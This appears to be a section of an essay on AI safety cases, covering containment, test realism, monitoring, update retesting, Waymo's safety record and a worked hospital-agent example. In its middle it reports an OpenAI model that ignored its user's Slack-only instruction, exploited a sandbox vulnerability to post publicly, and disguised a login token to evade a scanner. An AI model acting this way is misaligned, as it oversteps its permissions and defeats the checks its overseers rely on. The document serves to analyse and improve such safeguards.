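OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the statement of 18 November, extends the approach to a model's whole life. A model begins in research, in isolated environments. OpenAI's employees may then use it, and later outside customers may too. Before each move, it needs a safety review of whether the combined protections are enough for what it can do and what it can reach. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it doesn't yet know how far to trust the model. It now trains frontier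 models without live internet access and says that isolation alone is not enough.

OpenAI also has its strongest models attack this containment to find gaps. This could easily be as dangerous as the July evaluation, and the September guidelines require a safety analysis first, which is close to what an engineer would call a hazard analysis of a test. However, the reviewers are less independent than a range safety officer. The possible checks on its decisions that OpenAI names are an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

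Stopping also puts a company at a disadvantage if its competitors carry on. OpenAI cited the cost of its September pause when it called for industry-wide limits on 30 November. Under these limits, developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first limit would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model.

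### Safer tests, weaker evidence

Every restriction on a test makes it less like the situation the testers want to know about, and a single difference can change the result greatly. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks. Giving the model the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. A rate measured without them may therefore greatly overstate the danger in ordinary use. Including them, however, makes the test a poor guide to what would happen if a thief copied the model and ran it without them.

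How much evidence a test loses when it is sealed off from the internet depends on what the test is for. In a capability evaluation, a model that takes over a sealed network has shown its ability as clearly as it would have with internet access. Failure is weaker evidence of inability when the network is sealed, because a real attacker could look things up and download tools. AISI allowed its agents online partly so that they could download tools. Testers who keep the network sealed can recover some of the lost evidence by installing tools in advance.

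This problem is worse for behaviour tests. To find out whether an agent would leave the permitted area, testers have to offer it what looks like a way out. A real way out endangers other people, but a model may recognise a fake one. AISI's later test of Astra was wholly simulated, so it put nobody at risk, but the model may have recognised the simulation.

Yet the open connections in July added less realism than one might expect. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5 had access to the real internet but convinced itself that it was in a simulation. AISI still can't say when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. If using a real target doesn't guarantee that the model will believe it is real, testers lose less by using a good imitation, and the case for exposing strangers to the test is weaker.

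If a live monitor blocks the agent's first action outside the rules, the testers learn that the agent tried the action but not how far it would have gone. The attempt is usually enough to decide whether to restrict the agent. To estimate how bad the outcome could have been, the testers could continue the run in a simulation from the point where the monitor intervened.

The hospital could replace its reminder service with a dummy that accepts and records messages. The testers would see every message the agent tried to send, and no patient would receive one. But the testers still would not know whether the agent would have sent the same messages if it had believed the patients were real.

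## From a tested model to a deployed system that changes

Suppose the example agent passes every test on the practice copy, and the dummy reminder service records no wrong messages. The hospital can then say that the model passed. Before letting the agent work on real appointments, the hospital must be able to claim that this system is safe in this use, which is a much larger claim. The test results support it only if the live system has the same configuration as the tested one, its tools and users are comparable, its safeguards work in the live setting, and nothing relevant has changed since the tests.

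Any of these conditions can fail without anyone noticing. The testers may have started every run with an empty memory, while the live agent keeps notes from earlier requests, such as one saying that clerks like repeat bookings tidied up. The testers wrote in full sentences, but a busy clerk writes "clear the dups pls". The alarm worked on the practice copy, but in the live system it may call an engineer who no longer works at the hospital.

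The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had the same worry about situational awareness, because a deployed system can learn things from its instructions, tools and memory that a short test of the model alone would not reveal.

### Is safety a property of the model?

If so much depends on the surroundings, it may make little sense to call a model safe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer safety questions by looking at the model alone.

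Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the phishing email, which might warn someone of a deadline and ask them to open a link. The text is ordinary, and the harm comes from the page behind the link, which the model has no access to. To stop a model from writing phishing emails, its developer would have to stop it from writing emails altogether. They make a similar argument about biology, where most of an attacker's questions would be ordinary ones about bioengineering. They conclude that defences against misuse should operate mainly where attackers use a model's output, as email scanners and lists of malicious links do.

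Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they expect the argument to apply less strongly to accidents. But it applies fairly well to the hospital's agent, because whether removing a booking harms anyone depends on what a clinician ordered, which the clerk's request doesn't mention. They also make exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

The argument becomes harder to support when a model's weights leave the developer's control. If a developer publishes the weights, or a thief copies them, whoever runs the model chooses its instructions, tools and safeguards, and the developer can no longer monitor it or ban an abusive user. Lee and colleagues distinguish control arguments from intrinsic arguments. A control argument must also claim that nobody will steal the weights or modify the system to unlock its dangerous abilities. An intrinsic argument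 is supposed to hold however anyone modifies or uses the system. Their example of an intrinsic argument includes training the model to refuse, but a person who has the weights can train the refusals away. Only a model that really lacks the ability to cause a particular harm would be safe from that harm in anyone's hands.

Narayanan and Kapoor would ask how much risk releasing a model adds to the risk from existing models and other technology. With this approach, they and others found that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws, but substantial risk of sexual images made without consent. The finding about software flaws predates Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra by about two years, so an open model with their capabilities would need a new assessment. Models that can carry out a whole attack also weaken the premise about missing context. An agent that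 breaks into a network and copies patient files has far more context about the crime than a model that wrote one email, though an attacker can still split the work into tasks that look harmless.

O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, divide the whole-system safety case into a model module, which covers evaluations and guardrails, and a system module, which covers the system's hazards and controls.

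Habli and colleagues also say that a model cannot produce harm unless someone with hostile aims and the necessary resources uses its answer. That is true, but a toxic release also needs wind to reach anybody. A developer has much more influence over its model than over hostile strangers, so it has good reason to do what it can to reduce the model's contribution to harm.

### The failures OpenAI's tests had missed

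A change in the model can undermine tests that had seemed adequate, as one of OpenAI's deployments shows. OpenAI gave a limited internal group access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) reports that the model then did things that the pre-deployment evaluations had not revealed.

In one case the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which asked for a public submission on GitHub. Its sandbox, the closed environment it ran in, blocked outside access, so the model spent an hour finding a vulnerability and then made the submission. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen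 the method, and several later record entries cite it.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the software that ran an evaluation. A scanner detected a login token and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together while its program ran. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

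Earlier models usually stopped when they met a barrier like the sandbox. This had served as a safeguard, although nobody had designed it or listed it as one, and it was lost with the new model.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new adversarial tests. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and trained the new model to do better. It also built a monitor that checks the model's whole course of action, because each step can look acceptable even when the sequence does not. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue but probably wants the job finished.

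Monitoring the whole sequence will not catch everything either. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) points out that checking actions against rules doesn't show what the agent knew. Also checking each action against the agent's reasons helps, but an agent can still pass by selecting true facts that mislead.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases with new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The misses included an attempt to log in to other employees' machines without a good reason, which failed, and a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill on its machine, which timed out. A stricter grader would have rated both actions by what would have happened if they had succeeded.

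OpenAI doesn't say how many cases it replayed. If it replayed 20 serious ones and caught them all, the true miss rate for such cases could still be as high as 14%. The model also doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in a replay. More importantly, OpenAI designed the safeguards with these incidents in mind, so the replay is better evidence that OpenAI fixed known problems than that the safeguards would catch new ones. The company reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but it would rely mainly on its monitors to detect any. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation that no such monitor covered.

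OpenAI concludes that developers cannot anticipate every behaviour with a fixed set of tests, so they should start with limited, monitored use and be able to pause it. This advice is sound if the first stage is contained, but the public submission shows that in this case it was not fully contained.

### Keeping the argument true

A safety case has to remain true after approval. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) warns that an agent's prompts, tools and underlying model may change too fast for people to revise the case by hand.

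The most basic protection is to write down when the argument stops applying. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends defining these limits by model version, deployment setting and level of capability. DeepMind's four-month period was a poor substitute, because a developer spends that time improving some of the abilities the model must lack for the argument to hold. For example, situational awareness and planning make an agent more useful but may also make it better at avoiding oversight.

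A safety case also needs re-evaluation triggers, which are events that require someone to check it again. A supplier's release of a new model is a trigger that is easy to overlook. *Recursive Governance* (2026) explains that the customer's ordinary change procedures won't catch it because the change happens outside the customer's organisation. The update can also invalidate the monitoring. If a monitor looks for departures from the old model's usual behaviour, it may raise false alarms about the new one or, worse, give a false sense of coverage. The paper recommends suspending the agent at once until it passes a new validation. The hospital's Requirement 5 is milder. It holds the agent's changes for an engineer's approval, and an urgent repair can still go ahead.

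*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends retesting after every update by replaying a library of recorded faults. A separate validator checks whether the model's response is acceptable, regardless of how closely its wording matches the earlier response. The tutorial also recommends logging the model's version with every decision, so that an investigator can tell which version made it.

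Lee and colleagues offer a pattern for arguing that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer shows that it followed its change procedure, that the new version is not significantly worse than the old one on safety benchmarks, and that measurements from operation stay within limits set in advance. The comparison between versions is the weak part. If the old version failed 3 runs in 300 and the new one fails 9, the observed failure rate has tripled, but the difference is not statistically significant by a standard test. Small losses can also accumulate. Ten updates that each raised the failure rate by a fifth would multiply it by about six, even though each version would differ little from the one before. The developer should also compare every version with a fixed limit.

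Releasing an update gradually limits the damage if the retest missed something. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) cites the bank Nubank, which keeps versions of its prompts, evaluates changes offline and then releases them in stages. The hospital could start with one clinic. It should also be able to return to the previous version, although this would not undo the leak of a patient record.

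Measurements from daily operation can show that an assumption is wrong before anyone is hurt. Engineers call a measurement a safety performance indicator when it checks a particular part of the safety case. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) connects these indicators to the risk assessment behind the safety case, so that engineers can revise the estimated risk as measurements come in. The paper uses the example of an aircraft that taxis by itself.

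Suppose the hospital's case assumes that the agent will try to remove at most 2.6 genuine appointments a year. If the comparison program catches four attempts in the first two months, no patient has missed treatment, but the assumption is almost certainly wrong, because at that rate four or more attempts would occur in two months only about one time in a thousand. Staff therefore need to report and count the errors that the safeguards caught as well as those that got through. They also need to know how to respond. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which covers AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, says that every signal from a monitor must lead to a response, such as replanning, switching to a backup or stopping.

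Dynamic safety cases, which Cârlan and colleagues proposed for frontier AI in 2024, combine these pieces. As Lee and colleagues describe the proposal, a management system links claims to live measurements and helps people revise the safety case semi-automatically as the AI system changes. Such software could flag a claim whose evidence comes from an old version of the model, or an indicator that has crossed its limit.

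Deciding whether the argument still holds is harder to automate. *Towards Safe World Models* found little direct evidence on automatic re-certification for the systems it covers. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on coding agents, each version of the argument lists its owners, its approved scope and the conditions that would invalidate it. Agents may do much of the updating, but accountable people keep authority over decisions with serious consequences.

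An indicator can check only assumptions that someone has written down. For example, OpenAI's older models stopped trying when they hit a barrier, but nobody would have tracked this on a dashboard without first recognising it as an assumption. Incident reports are valuable because people can use them to describe things that nobody thought to measure.

### What driverless cars offer as a precedent

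Driverless cars have the most developed safety arguments of any learning-based system that changes in service. ISO 21448, one of two standards that shape the practice, was published in 2022. It covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the intended function isn't good enough for the situation or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. The deletion of the weekly patients' appointments is a hazard of this kind. Engineers look for situations that turn a known weakness into a hazard, and try to reduce the number of hazardous situations they don't yet know about.

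UL 4600, first published in 2020, calls for a safety case covering the whole autonomous product and lists topics the case must address. It also calls for safety performance indicators, so that the developer can correct the case using experience on the road. It doesn't set an acceptable crash rate, so the developer has to justify its own limit. Buhl and colleagues would agree that following a standard is not enough, because a safety case must be about the outcome.

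Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, described its approach to safety in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023). The company aims for the absence of unreasonable risk. It considers hazards from the vehicle's design, from how the vehicle drives and from running the fleet, and it continues to assess them after launch. Waymo had to approve its first driverless trips before it had much data on driverless crashes.

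Waymo reports more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. Its detailed figures cover the first 220.6 million miles, with 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.91 for human drivers. Waymo calculates the human figure for the areas where its cars drive, leaves out motorways, and adjusts for injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

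The company made these comparisons itself, though it has published the methods in peer-reviewed journals and the crash reports are public. The independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million earlier miles. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers across four markets, but a higher rate than for human drivers in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo reports 79% fewer injury crashes in Austin through March 2026, but that figure covers a later period and a narrower kind of crash.

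The evidence on injuries is strong for the places where Waymo operates, but the evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the national average, human driving would lead to only about three deaths in 270 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison. Quartz (2026) also reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on mapped city streets. The total combines results from several years in which the software changed, so it includes no miles driven by a new release.

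Waymo can compensate for this because it would notice a bad release quickly. When it published an earlier update, Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week. At 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, it would expect about three a week, compared with about sixteen if a release made the cars only as safe as human drivers. The illustrative hospital handles only about five requests a week to remove duplicates. If an update doubled the agent's rate of wrong deletions from one in 200 to one in 100, the hospital would go from about one wrong deletion a year to between two and three, and it might take years to notice the change from the totals.

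The hospital can still follow Waymo in limiting where a system may operate and widening those limits as evidence comes in, but other parts of the precedent don't carry over. Waymo controls its driving software and its fleet, whereas the hospital's supplier decides when the model changes. Driving has a common unit of exposure, the mile, and a regulator that requires crash reports, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent for agents. Other drivers are often careless but rarely try to cause a crash, while someone who hides instructions in a bug report is trying to cause harm. An injury crash is also hard to overlook, but neither of the organisations that Anthropic first contacted about its models' intrusions had noticed them.

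### The argument for the hospital's agent

The hospital can now assemble its argument for Requirement 4, which came from the analysis of the deleted weekly appointments. The requirement concerns the program that compares the displayed appointments with clinicians' orders. All the results below are invented.

| Part of the argument | The hospital's entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The live software omits, or shows wrongly, an appointment that a clinician has ordered |
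| Requirement | Within ten minutes of every change, and after every nightly job, a program that the agent cannot edit must compare the appointments with the orders |
| Safeguard | If any appointment is missing or wrong, the program alerts the engineer on duty and pauses the agent |
| Test | Testers remove, alter and hide appointments by hand on the practice copy, in every clinic |
| First result | The program misses 6 of 300 planted errors, all during the nightly job |
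| Result after repair | It catches 300 of 300 by day and 300 of 300 during the nightly job |
| Claim | With this configuration, the program reports at least 99% of such errors within ten minutes |

After the repair, the testers plant new errors as well as replaying the six that the program missed, because replaying alone would show only that the engineers had fixed those six. They test the nightly job separately because that is where the program had failed. If only 30 of the 300 new errors had fallen during the job, catching all 30 would have shown only that the miss rate there was no more than about 10%, by the rule of three.

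The claim is about the live software, but the errors were on the practice copy, so staff also run a weekly check on the live software. They keep an appointment there for an invented patient, in a slot that no real patient can use. Each week they delete it and check that the engineer's phone rings and the agent stops. This would reveal an out-of-date phone number, which no test on the practice copy could do.

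A reviewer can attach several defeaters to the claim. For example, the agent might change a clinician's order to match a wrong appointment, so that the comparison finds no mismatch. The hospital therefore keeps the orders in a separate system for which the agent has no password. The agent might also find an administrator's password and switch the program off. Published tests show that some models could do this, so the hospital removes every such password from the machines the agent can reach. It cannot rule out having missed one, so this defeater stays on record as unresolved.

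The residual risk also includes errors that the program misses or reports too late. Suppose the agent has handled 300 different requests to remove duplicates without deleting a genuine appointment. That supports an error rate of at most 1%, or 2.6 wrong deletions a year at five requests a week. If the program misses at most 1% of those, about one wrong deletion every 38 years will go unreported. An engineer may need up to an hour from the deletion to restore the appointment in the cases that are reported. If the deleted appointments are spread evenly over the next 400 clinic hours, one in 400 will be due within that hour, which adds about one missed appointment every 150 years.

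Together these come to one in roughly 30 years. The figure applies only to these requests and assumes that nothing makes the agent and the program fail together. It leaves out the database rule in Requirement 3, which should reduce the risk further. Planting more errors would lower the limit on unreported deletions if the program caught them all, but only a faster response would help with the late ones. The person responsible for clinical safety has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk, including the doubt about passwords, and sign for it.

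Several events would require a retest:

- **The supplier changes the model.** Testers repeat the 300 requests and check whether the new model can interfere with the comparison program.
- **The agent gets a new tool or permission.** Engineers reopen the hazard analysis before they run any tests.
- **Staff record a second wrong deletion within a month.** The agent goes back to needing approval until someone finds the cause.
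- **Anyone changes the display, the nightly job or the comparison program.** Testers plant a new set of errors.

The agent rewrites the display software, so the last of these could happen several times a day. The hospital therefore has the deployment server plant 60 errors on the practice copy before each release and run the full 600 every week. If none of the 60 is missed, the result supports a claim that the miss rate is at most 5%, which is enough to catch a badly broken release. The agent must not be able to edit these tests either.

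This evidence supports the claim about reporting missing and wrong appointments, but not the claim that the agent is safe to use on the appointment software. None of the planted errors or requests tested whether the agent lets unauthorised staff read patient records, and none covered the program that prints reminder letters. Planting ten thousand more errors in the appointments would not test either. The hospital could reasonably let the agent mark duplicate bookings for removal without approval, and have an engineer approve every change to the search page, the error logs and the reminder letters until it has analysed and tested those too.
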